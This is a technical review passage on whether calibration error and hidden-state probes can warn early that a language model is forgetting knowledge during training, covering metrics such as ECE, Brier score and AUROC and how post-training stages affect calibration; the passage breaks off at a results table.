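# Calibration error and hidden-state probes as early warnings that a language model is losing knowledge

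## What the two signals are and what they are meant to warn of

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts step by step. Training can remove knowledge as well as add it. A model that names a novel's author correctly may get the same question wrong thousands of steps later, because training on other material changed the weights the answer depended on. Researchers call this forgetting, and two kinds of measurement might give warning of it. The first is calibration error, the gap between the confidence a model expresses in its answers and how often those answers are right. The second comes from a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the model's hidden states, the vectors of numbers that the model computes at each layer for each token.

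An early warning would be useful because training teams learn that a model has lost knowledge from test scores, which they get only now and then. *Bielik 11B v3* (Ociepa, Flis and colleagues, 2026) describes this routine for a model built mainly for Polish. The team saved copies of the model at set intervals and ran each copy on a Polish and an English benchmark suite, using separate machines so that testing would not compete with training. They observed that a decline in the scores usually pointed to trouble in the training data and seldom reversed. This is one team's experience, reported without a count of cases, but if it holds more widely, it is too late to prevent the decline by the time the scores show it.

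*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes closer monitoring while its developers adapted DeepSeek-V4 models to operations research. Every 500 training steps, a dashboard logged the usual signs of a healthy run, such as the loss and the size of the gradients, along with how well the model predicted held-out text from the new domain and a "syntax health score" for code it wrote on 200 plain Python problems. People read the dashboard by eye and could pause the run to inspect the recent data after a lasting fall in syntax health. More frequent testing is possible but takes machine time. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that, for the 32-billion-parameter version of this openly documented model family from the Allen Institute for AI, 36 hours of fine-tuning runs required about 12 more hours of evaluating, merging and confirming.

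### The stages of training and their checkpoints

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of general text. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Its developers then added midtraining, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as any phase between pretraining and post-training. Midtraining data lean towards code, mathematics and instructions, with general text still mixed in. Olmo 3's developers used another 100 billion tokens for this, and a further 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model's size, to train it to handle long documents.

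Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on prompts paired with good answers. Preference training, which uses judgements of which of two answers is better, is commonly done in two ways. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate reward model on the judgements, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. The last stage is reinforcement learning on checkable answers, where a program tests whether a sum or a piece of code is right and the result serves as the reward. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that its developers preferred this to RLHF because every prompt in their data allowed an unambiguous check, so they didn't need a reward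 model, whose noise might mislead the training. This order of stages is common, but some models skip stages. Mellum 2 went directly from SFT to reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and one Olmo 3 variant skips both SFT and preference training.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one point in training. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, released six, one from the end of each stage: pretraining, midtraining, long-context extension, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues also released the intermediate checkpoints from base-model training. End-of-stage checkpoints can show that a model lost an ability between the end of SFT and the end of DPO, but a researcher needs checkpoints from within the stage to find out whether the model's confidence or its hidden states changed first.

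### Three things that go by the name of degradation

People who say that a model has degraded may mean one of three things. The first is erasure, where stored information is gone and neither prompting the model nor reading its hidden states would recover it. The second is suppression, where the information is still there but the model no longer outputs it. The third is miscalibration, where the model answers as well as before but its confidence no longer matches how often it is right. Erasure and suppression both lower test scores, but miscalibration does not.

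*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explicitly distinguishes erasure from suppression. The study used OLMo 2, whose training text is public, so the researchers could check that a fact had been in it. When the model answers such a fact wrongly, they call the case latent knowledge if the internal signals remain strong and weight-level erasure if those are weak too. On rare facts, their probes scored 84%, while the model answered 54% correctly. These figures measure different things, so the 30-point gap is not the share of facts that were suppressed. A weak signal on these facts also does not establish erasure, because they concerned entities that occur only once in the training text, and the model may never have stored them.

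A fact that returns without being taught again is better evidence that a model can store facts it cannot access. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a transformer (the standard architecture of language models) on invented biographies of two groups of people until it recalled everything about them. They then continued training on new people only, whose details overlapped with those of one old group. Recall of the other group's facts collapsed, then partly recovered, although none of those facts reappeared in the training data, and afterwards slowly eroded. A simplified mathematical version of the process suggests that learning the new facts pushed all the old hidden states in one common direction, which favoured the new answers but left the differences between old facts nearly untouched. Even when recall was lowest, the correct answer for most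 of the old facts still ranked first among the answers in its half of the vocabulary. The later erosion came from small changes to individual facts, which accumulated. Researchers could not have distinguished the collapse from the erosion using a single accuracy score taken during the run.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured how much time can separate the two losses. They pretrained small transformers on an artificial grammar, one version of which let every symbol expand in six interchangeable ways, and then fine-tuned them on text that used only three of the six. The share of deleted expansions in the models' output dropped from one half to almost nothing early in fine-tuning. The hidden states still represented deleted and kept expansions as equivalent, and began to separate them only after orders of magnitude more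 steps. Halving the learning rate, the size of each training step, doubles the time until the deleted expansions are suppressed and quadruples the time until the representations decay. Luo and colleagues saw a similar gap in a model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one.

In these experiments the outputs changed first and the hidden states last, so a probe would not have given the earlier warning. It would have shown that the information had survived, but not that the model was about to suppress it. However, the fine-tuning data deliberately excluded the deleted expansions, which amounts to teaching the model to drop them. Accidental loss during ordinary training may follow a different order.

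Traces of suppressed facts can also survive in the output probabilities. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers trained a model on facts one after another and identified those for which it could no longer answer any held-out question correctly. When the original training had repeated plain statements of such a fact, the log-probability of a standard statement of it kept about 69% of the increase from that training. The model mostly answered questions about the forgotten facts with the newest fact.

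What a model knows therefore depends on how one asks. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) build this into their definition of knowledge in *Inside-Out*. For each question, they pair every correct candidate answer with every incorrect one and measure the share of pairs in which a given scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. They call this share external knowledge if the method uses only the model's output probabilities, and internal knowledge if it may also use hidden states. Across about 1,700 questions and three open models, internal knowledge exceeded external by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. For 9% of the questions, the hidden-state classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The sense of "knowledge" that matters for a warning is the narrower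 one that test scores track, which is the set of questions a model can answer correctly under a stated way of asking. Both erasure and suppression shrink this set.

Miscalibration alone does not show that a model is losing knowledge. Calibration needs separate attention because post-training can harm it even while accuracy improves (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*).

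### Confidence and calibration error

A model is calibrated if, at every confidence level, its confidence matches the fraction of its answers that are right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.7 should be right. Measuring calibration requires the model's confidence in each answer and a mark of right or wrong.

Token confidence is the probability that the model's output layer gives to its answer. The output layer computes a score, the logit, for every possible next token, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. For a multiple-choice question, *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies softmax to only the logits for the letters A to D. For instance, logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give A a confidence of 0.61. Dividing all four by two lowers that confidence to 0.43, but A remains the answer. Temperature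 scaling, a standard repair for a badly calibrated model, divides the logits by a number fitted on validation data, so it can change confidence a good deal without changing any answers.

Confidence is harder to measure for free-form answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which penalises long answers, so researchers often correct for length. They can also show the model its own proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and measure the probability the model assigns to the word "True". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) call this probability P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*.

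Verbalized confidence is the confidence a model states when asked, such as "I am 80% sure". It works for almost any task and needs no access to token probabilities, but it changes with the wording of the prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that it cannot replace token confidence, since a model may be well calibrated on one and poorly calibrated on the other. Token confidence also depends on format. Kadavath and colleagues found that their large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but clearly worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. Anyone comparing checkpoints has to use the same prompt for each, or they will mistake the effect of a format change for a change in the model.

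The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $M$ the number of bins and $B_m$ the set of answers in bin $m$. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and the answers fall into two bins. The first holds 60 answers, with mean confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.8, and the second holds 40, with mean confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.5. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.1 in each bin, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.10. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of answers, but bins of equal width can give a different ECE for the same model.

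The ECE has a blind spot as well. A model that gave every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy would score a perfect zero and would tell nobody which answers to doubt. The Brier score guards against this. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i-y_i)^2$$

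A lower Brier score is better, and a constant confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25. Discrimination is a separate property that describes how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. It is measured by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random confidence scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

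The 100 answers above show how far these measures can diverge. Of the 100, 68 are right (48 in the larger group and 20 in the smaller). Keep the answers as they are and change only the confidences:

| Confidence given to the same 100 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 in the larger group, 0.6 in the smaller | 0.10 | 0.206 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 in the larger group, 0.5 in the smaller | 0 | 0.196 | 0.67 |
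| 0.68 for every answer | 0 | 0.218 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 for each right answer, 0.4 for each wrong one | 0.40 | 0.160 | 1.00 |

Lowering every confidence by 0.1 fixes the calibration without changing discrimination. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.68 keeps the ECE perfect but eliminates discrimination. The confidences in the last row perfectly separate correct from incorrect answers but have by far the worst ECE. A study therefore measures the wrong property if it uses AUROC to conclude that "calibration got worse" or ECE to conclude that confidence "stopped being informative."

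Computing any of these figures requires marking each answer right or wrong, and those marks are enough to compute accuracy on the same questions. Calibration error therefore saves a training team no labelling, and it is useful as an early warning only if it changes before accuracy does.

### How to build a probe

A linear probe computes $\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$, where $h$ is a hidden state, $w$ a list of learned weights, $b$ a learned constant, and $\sigma$ a function that converts the result to a probability. To build one, a researcher chooses a layer and a token position, runs the model on many questions, and stores the hidden state from that position with a label for each question. The researcher then fits $w$ and $b$ by logistic regression and tests the probe on questions held out of the fitting.

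Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tested whether hidden states could predict if a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, was about to write code that would pass its tests. For each of 444 programming tasks, Di Cicco recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, in each of the top eight of its 36 layers. Each hidden state was a vector of 2,560 numbers. After rescaling these numbers and compressing them to their main directions of variation, Di Cicco fitted the regression to predict whether the code passed. Di Cicco trained it on 80% of the tasks, tested it on the other 20%, and repeated this over 50 random splits. Each time, Di Cicco chose the layer using only the training tasks, because picking the layer with the best test score would have inflated the result.

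The probe reached an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone reached 0.657, presumably because longer tasks tend to be harder, so the probe might have been detecting only length. Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from each of the 2,560 numbers and refitted the probe, and the AUROC fell only to 0.842. This check rules out one superficial explanation for one model, but not others, such as the probe detecting cues to a task's difficulty that have little to do with this model's abilities.

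Probes differ most in their labels, though researchers use the same word for all of them. A correct-answer probe predicts whether a given answer is true. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes one for multiple-choice questions, a classifier that takes the hidden state at a token belonging to each option and predicts whether that option is right. Gekhman and colleagues' classifier, which scores question-answer pairs, is also a correct-answer probe. Di Cicco's is an own-answer probe, which predicts whether the model's own answer will be right. Kadavath and colleagues trained an early predictor of a similar kind called P(IK), for "I know", an added output that estimates from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. It generalized partially to new kinds of task but was poorly calibrated on them.

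Other probes detect things unrelated to knowledge. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, studied probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and refusals. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, trained probes to predict that a response will start repeating itself endlessly. Such work can show how probes behave when a model changes or how to time an alarm, but not whether a fact is still in the model.

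The meaning of a drop in a probe's scores also depends on the label it was trained to predict. Suppose a model loses a tenth of the facts in a test set. If the facts are erased, a correct-answer probe will be worse at separating true answers from false ones, so its AUROC will drop. If the facts are only suppressed, the probe may show no change. An own-answer probe that works properly will keep its AUROC, but its average output will fall because more of the model's answers are now wrong. A monitor could raise an alarm when either AUROC or average output drops, so a study has to state which one it used.

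Researchers train a frozen probe once, on one checkpoint, and apply it unchanged to later ones, but they train a refitted probe again on each checkpoint. Duan's probes are frozen in this sense, and they can go out of date when fine-tuning changes the model. De Negri and colleagues instead use "frozen" for a probe that reads the model's own unmodified hidden states, in contrast to one trained together with extra adapter layers.

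### Onset and lead time

The onset is the point at which the failure counts as having begun under a rule set in advance, such as the first checkpoint at which accuracy is five points below its earlier peak. Lead time is how long before the onset a signal first raises an alarm. De Negri and colleagues measure it in tokens within a single response and subtract the onset from the alarm, so early warnings have negative values. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) measures it in training steps and subtracts the alarm from the onset, so early warnings have positive values. This convention is more natural for a training run. If accuracy falls below the threshold at step 6,000 and the alarm came at step 5,000, the lead time is 1,000 steps. With a checkpoint only every 500 steps, both times are known only to within 500 steps.

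## What each signal can miss in principle

A signal can only have a lead time if it responds to the loss at all, and calibration error need not. Suppose a model gives every answer in a test set the same confidence. All the answers then fall into one bin, and the ECE is the distance between that confidence and the accuracy. The Brier score is the square of this distance plus a term that depends on accuracy alone:

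$$\mathrm{BS}=(\mathrm{conf}-\mathrm{acc})^2+\mathrm{acc}\,(1-\mathrm{acc})$$

Let the model start with accuracy and confidence both at 0.80, and change one or both:

| Change | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.160 |
| Both fall | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.240 |
| Only confidence rises | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.183 |
| Only accuracy falls | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.280 |

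If a calibrated model's accuracy and confidence fall together, it can lose a quarter of the questions it could answer while its expected calibration error (ECE) stays at zero. If only its confidence rises, the ECE would trigger an alarm even though every answer is the same as before. The ECE rises with the loss only if accuracy falls more than confidence, and even then only from some starting points. A model with accuracy 0.80 and confidence 0.70 has an ECE of 0.10, and if only its accuracy drops to 0.70, the ECE falls to zero.

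The ECE can also improve because the model becomes more accurate. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points this out for reinforcement learning and therefore reports a second metric that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. A monitor should at least record whether confidence is above or below accuracy, because the ECE discards that information.

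Accuracy has by definition hardly changed before the onset, so in the one-bin case an early change in the ECE must come from confidence. A training team can track average confidence without grading any answers. With several bins, the ECE can also change when the model redistributes its confidence among answers, even if average confidence and accuracy stay the same. The choice of thresholds can make a signal look earlier than it is, too. An ECE alarm set at 0.03 may well go off before an onset defined as a five-point fall in accuracy, but so would an accuracy alarm set at three points.

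The two terms in the Brier formula are a special case of a general split. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) defines refinement error as the loss that remains after the best possible remapping of a classifier's confidences, and calibration error as the amount by which that remapping reduces the loss. Temperature scaling changes only the calibration error. In a two-class model that the paper solves exactly, a classifier has a confidence level, which describes how confident it is, and an expertise level, which describes how well it separates the classes. The classifier is calibrated when the two levels are equal, but they can differ. Losing knowledge would lower the expertise level, but calibration error measures only the mismatch between the levels, so it can miss the loss if the confidence level falls too.

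Refinement error is closer to what a monitor needs, but it can improve as accuracy falls. In the one-bin case it equals acc(1 − acc), which is largest at an accuracy of 0.50. If a model's accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.20, its refinement error would fall from 0.25 to 0.16, because most of its answers would be wrong and their correctness would be easier to predict.

Berta and colleagues also show that the two errors reach their lowest points at different times in training. Their main example is an image classifier, but the mechanism they describe is common in deep learning. After many passes over the same data, a network separates the training examples almost perfectly and becomes very confident. It is then overconfident on new examples, though its ability to distinguish the classes may still be improving. Fine-tuning often makes several passes over its data, so ECE can rise at that stage while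 the model is still learning as well as when it is losing knowledge.

### Why next-token training ties confidence to accuracy

Whether a model's confidence falls along with its accuracy depends largely on what its training rewards. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of a model that is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. If the model lowered its confidence to 60%, the part of the loss that depends on this confidence would fall from 0.696 to 0.673 per question. Because the change is so simple, training that minimises the loss should make it.

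They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no remapping of the confidence in its top answer would lower its loss on them. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) had already proved an approximate version of this equivalence for predictors in general in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, need only a short calculation for a weaker result. Take the set $A$ of all texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Multiply their probabilities by a factor $s$ and rescale so that everything still sums to one. Write $p(A)$ for the share of such texts in the training distribution and $\hat p(A)$ for their share in the model's own output. Apart from a constant, the loss is then

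$$L(s)=-p(A)\log s+\log\bigl(1+(s-1)\,\hat p(A)\bigr)$$

and its slope at $s=1$ is $\hat p(A)-p(A)$. If the model produces such texts too often or too rarely, the slope is not zero and a small rescaling would reduce the loss. As Kalai and colleagues note, this covers one threshold only and so guarantees less than a low ECE.

None of this proves that a real training run reaches such a point. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining finds every adjustment that is easy for the model to learn. They argue that an adjustment to confidence is easy if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it writes the first word. For longer answers, they sample 50 responses, group them by meaning and use the largest group's share as the confidence. When the answer is a single multiple-choice letter, this share estimates the token confidence.

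The idea was tested on Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, a small add-on was trained to predict the distribution of the model's answers from a school mathematics problem alone. Where the add-on predicted well, the model was also well calibrated. Step-by-step reasoning breaks the condition because the model usually cannot predict its final answer at the start. Base models that reasoned this way on mathematics were poorly calibrated because they were underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but they gave it less often than its accuracy would justify.

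The theorem also applies only to material on which the model is at a minimum of the loss. In theory, then, the ECE may give no early warning of forgetting, though these studies did not measure this. While old material stays in the training mix, training keeps moving the model's confidence on it towards its accuracy. If the model forgets the material gradually, confidence and accuracy should fall together, and the ECE should stay near zero. If the old material drops out of the mix, training no longer makes this correction. The ECE may then rise, but the theory gives no reason to expect it to rise before accuracy falls.

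### Why reward maximization need not

Rewarding right answers doesn't push a model toward calibrated probabilities as cross-entropy does. For example, a group of questions might look alike to the model, with answer A right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. If the model gives A with probability $q$, its expected reward is 0.6$q$ + 0.4(1 − $q$), or 0.4 + 0.2$q$, which is highest at $q$ = 1. Cross-entropy would be lowest at $q$ = 0.6. If reward training moves the model from $q$ = 0.6 to $q$ = 1, it still prefers A, and A is still right 60% of the time, but the ECE rises from 0 to 0.40.

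Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the general rule that pure reward maximization puts all the probability on the outputs with the highest reward. A model can divide that probability among several correct responses and earn the same reward, so Ma and colleagues' claim that every optimum puts all of it on a single response is too strong. Full confidence is fine on questions the model always gets right, but it becomes a problem if it carries over to questions the model gets wrong. Ma and colleagues expect this to happen because a very sharp preference persists through small changes to the prompt.

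RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, and this softens the effect. With original probabilities $\pi_0$, reward $r$ and a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best attainable probabilities are

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{\,r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes them sum to one. In the example above, the average rewards for A and B are 0.6 and 0.4. A penalty strength of 1 would raise the probability of A only from 0.60 to 0.65, but a strength of 0.1 would raise it to 0.92. The penalty therefore limits the overconfidence without removing its cause.

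The problem comes from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a method in which the model states a confidence with its answer, and the reward combines correctness with a Brier penalty on that confidence. If the two parts count equally, an answer that is right with probability $p$ earns $p^2$ on average when the stated confidence is also $p$. The model then earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that likelihood as its confidence.

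Ma and colleagues argue that combining the two aims still involves a trade-off, because for an overconfident model the direction that improves accuracy conflicts with the direction that improves calibration. They reason that more confident responses tend to be right, so favouring right responses also raises confidence. However, their calibration gradient holds accuracy fixed, and higher accuracy by itself narrows the gap between an overconfident model's confidence and its accuracy, so the conflict is less inevitable than their proposition suggests.

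Supervised fine-tuning uses cross-entropy, so Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to preserve calibration on questions like those it trains on. They have no such expectation for DPO or reinforcement learning, though their theory does not rule out calibration there. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) later found that the instruction-tuned model had both higher accuracy and a higher ECE than its base version in all six pairs it compared. This combination would mislead anyone who treats a higher ECE as a sign of lost knowledge.

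### What a probe can miss

A probe can miss damage in layers after the one it reads, though it does not depend on how the model expresses confidence. Suppose a probe reads layer 20 of a 32-layer model. For a given prompt, the hidden states at layer 20 depend only on the prompt and the weights up to that layer. If training damages only layers 21 to 32, or only the output layer, the probe's inputs stay exactly the same. Its score will not change however bad the answers become, and refitting it makes no difference.

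Damage at or before layer 20 may also leave a refitted probe accurate. Training might move the information to a different direction in the hidden state, where the refitted probe can still read it but the later layers no longer use it, so the model's answers get worse. A frozen probe's accuracy could drop in this case, but it could drop just as far if the later layers had adapted to the new direction and the model had lost nothing.

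A refitted probe can also stay accurate because it learns the task from its fresh labels. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue that, in terms of information, reading a property out of hidden states is no different from learning the task from the labels. They start from the data-processing inequality, a theorem that computing on data cannot add information, which means hidden states contain no more information about a label than the input text does. In their experiments on identifying parts of speech with the early language model BERT, hidden states gave higher estimates of information than a control in only five of eleven languages, and most of what the probes used was available from the words alone.

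A linear probe can miss the loss of a stored fact if that fact is predictable from other information. For example, a probe tested on held-out people can predict nationality from a surname, and would continue to do so after the model had lost the fact itself. The risk is lower for birthdays, which the probe cannot infer from other people's birthdays.

### Hidden state, scores and answer

The usual evidence for suppression is a probe that finds the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, show how little this establishes about where the model went wrong. Let $Z$ be the right answer, $R$ the hidden state just before the output layer, $S$ the scores that the output layer computes for the candidate answers, and $\hat Z$ the candidate with the highest score. Since the model computes $S$ from $R$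 and then picks $\hat Z$ from $S$, the data-processing inequality gives

$$H(Z\mid \hat Z)\;\ge\;H(Z\mid S)\;\ge\;H(Z\mid R)$$

Here $H(Z\mid R)$ is the average uncertainty, in bits, that an ideal observer who knows $R$ still has about the right answer. Each step along the chain can discard information that later steps cannot restore. Comparing a probe's accuracy with the model's covers both steps at once, so it cannot show which step lost the answer.

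Their counterexample has only two possible answers, 0 and 1, which are equally likely to be right. The hidden state is simply the right answer, $R=Z$. The score for answer 0 is always 0, and the score for answer 1 is $Z-2$:

| Right answer | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Model's answer | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The model always answers 0 and is wrong half the time. A probe on the hidden state is right on every one of those errors, but the information it uses also reaches the model's output scores. The score for answer 1 is −2 when 0 is correct and −1 when 1 is correct, so the right answer can always be recovered from the scores, and adding 1.5 to the score for answer 1 would correct all the mistakes. The hidden state and the scores both leave zero bits of uncertainty about the right answer, while the chosen answer leaves one bit,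 so the entire loss occurs when the model picks the highest score.

Softmax turns these scores into a token confidence of 0.88 when the model is right and 0.73 when it is wrong. Confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly (an AUROC of 1) and would have detected the errors as well as the probe did. Palit and colleagues produced a similar collapse in recall, in that most of the lost answers could still be read from the scores.

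Ravulapalli and Chadha derive a test from the chain. The test fits one decoder to the hidden state and another to the candidate scores, using the same trials for both. It then compares their log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability they give to the right answer, on held-out trials with differently worded prompts, and separately on those the model got wrong. If the output layer discards nothing, ideal decoders will do equally well. A repeatable advantage for the hidden-state decoder would be evidence that information is lost between the hidden state and the scores.

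The chain can fail for real decoders, which are not ideal. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information by what a limited decoder can extract, and shows that computation can create such information. For example, decrypting a message makes it readable to an ordinary reader, though it adds nothing for an observer with unlimited computing power. Similarly, a linear decoder may do better on the scores than on the hidden state they came from, and a linear probe's accuracy may fall only because the information has become harder to extract. The amount of data also matters. Ravulapalli and Chadha ran their test with 20 training examples for each possible answer, and detected no advantage for the hidden state on errors late in pretraining. Their models had to recall pairings stated in the prompt, not facts stored in the weights,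 though the chain applies to both.

The chain describes one computation at one checkpoint, so it does not determine what changes first during training. Suppose the hidden state leaves 0.2 bits of uncertainty about the right answer and the chosen answer leaves 0.8. Training could raise the first figure to nearly 0.8 without changing the second, and a good probe would then give an early warning. Training could also raise the second figure without changing the first, and the probe would then give no warning. Both orders are possible in theory, so finding out which is common requires measurements on real checkpoints.

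### The movements to expect

The table below applies these arguments to six kinds of change. It assumes a model that starts well calibrated and a correct-answer probe at a middle layer, scored by AUROC. The entries are expectations, not measurements, and "either way" means the arguments do not determine a direction.

| Type of degradation | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC of confidence | Frozen probe | Refitted probe |
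|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure at or before the probed layer, with confidence falling in step | Falls | No change | Either way | Falls | Falls |
| Erasure at or before the probed layer, with confidence staying high | Falls | Rises | Either way | Falls | Falls |
| Suppression in the layers after the probed one | Falls | Rises if confidence stays high, no change if it falls in step | Either way | No change | No change |
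| Output layer raises every confidence but keeps the same answers | No change | Rises | Little change | No change | No change |
| Output layer gives every answer a confidence equal to overall accuracy | No change | No change | Falls to 0.5 | No change | No change |
| Hidden states encode the same knowledge in new directions, and later layers adapt | No change | No change | No change | Falls | No change |

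## Output calibration measured before and after each stage of training

Most measurements of how post-training affects calibration compare finished models. Kadavath and colleagues tested RLHF-trained models on multiple-choice questions, using the probability of the answer letter as the confidence. The models looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing their logits by a single temperature of 2.5 made them fairly well calibrated on several test sets. On a question with two options, this temperature turns a confidence of 0.99 into 0.86 and one of 0.90 into 0.71. RLHF had mainly made the confidences more extreme, so the high ECE was not evidence that the models had lost knowledge.

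OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) also showed that calibration worsened after RLHF. Developers have rarely published such a comparison since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OLMo 3, and found dozens of benchmark scores but no calibration results. The evidence on individual stages of training therefore comes mostly from open models with eight billion parameters or fewer.

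According to *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) that the verbalized confidence of RLHF models was better calibrated than the probabilities of their answers. A study that measured only those probabilities could therefore conclude that RLHF had ruined a model's calibration, even though its verbalized confidence was still usable.

### From pretraining to RLHF

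*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) followed token confidence through more of the training process. To study pretraining, the researchers used Pythia, an open model family with many saved checkpoints. They tested the 1.4-billion-parameter version from step 256 to step 143,000, roughly doubling the step number each time. At each checkpoint, the model predicted a randomly chosen token of ordinary text, the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and the answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. Of these tasks, predicting the Wikipedia names comes closest to testing stored facts.

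On ordinary text, the ECE dropped early and then stayed low while accuracy kept rising. On the Wikipedia names, the earliest checkpoints were almost never right and very poorly calibrated, and training changed both accuracy and calibration more than it did on ordinary text. On MMLU, the ECE kept falling even though accuracy hardly rose above guessing. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so its ECE depends mostly on how far its confidence exceeds 0.25, and it can become better calibrated just by becoming less confident.

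To study post-training, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on two instruction datasets cut to the same size, Alpaca, which an OpenAI model wrote, and OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. They measured calibration after each of three passes over the data. The ECE rose with further passes in almost every run, and full fine-tuning on Alpaca damaged calibration most. With OpenAssistant, the ECE on MMLU was lower after the first pass than before tuning, then rose quickly. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca does more harm because its examples resemble one another, and a plot of the two datasets shows Alpaca's responses in tighter clusters. This remains a guess because they compared only two datasets, which also differ in who wrote them and in style.

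The fine-tuning method also mattered. With LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, further passes often changed the ECE by only about 0.001, whereas full fine-tuning made it visibly worse.

Zhu and colleagues then took the model that had made three passes over Alpaca, trained it with RLHF for three more, and saw no significant rise in the ECE. But they used LoRA for this stage, which had already kept the ECE nearly flat during instruction tuning, and they started from a model whose calibration was already damaged. Their experiment therefore does not show what RLHF without LoRA would do to a well-calibrated model.

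### Repairing the damage

In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) attribute poor calibration to preference training. A model trained on pairs of responses often comes to favour the preferred response more strongly than people do, which is called preference collapse. Xiao and colleagues argue that this effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not that letter is right. They measured token confidence in the chosen letter.

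They tried two repairs on four post-trained models, temperature scaling and further fine-tuning. The fine-tuning made five passes over 3,000 multiple-choice questions with their correct answer letters, drawn from MMLU, a medical exam set and an elementary science set. The table shows the results on 2,000 other questions from the same three sources.

| Model | ECE after post-training | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE after fine-tuning on questions | Accuracy before and after this fine-tuning |
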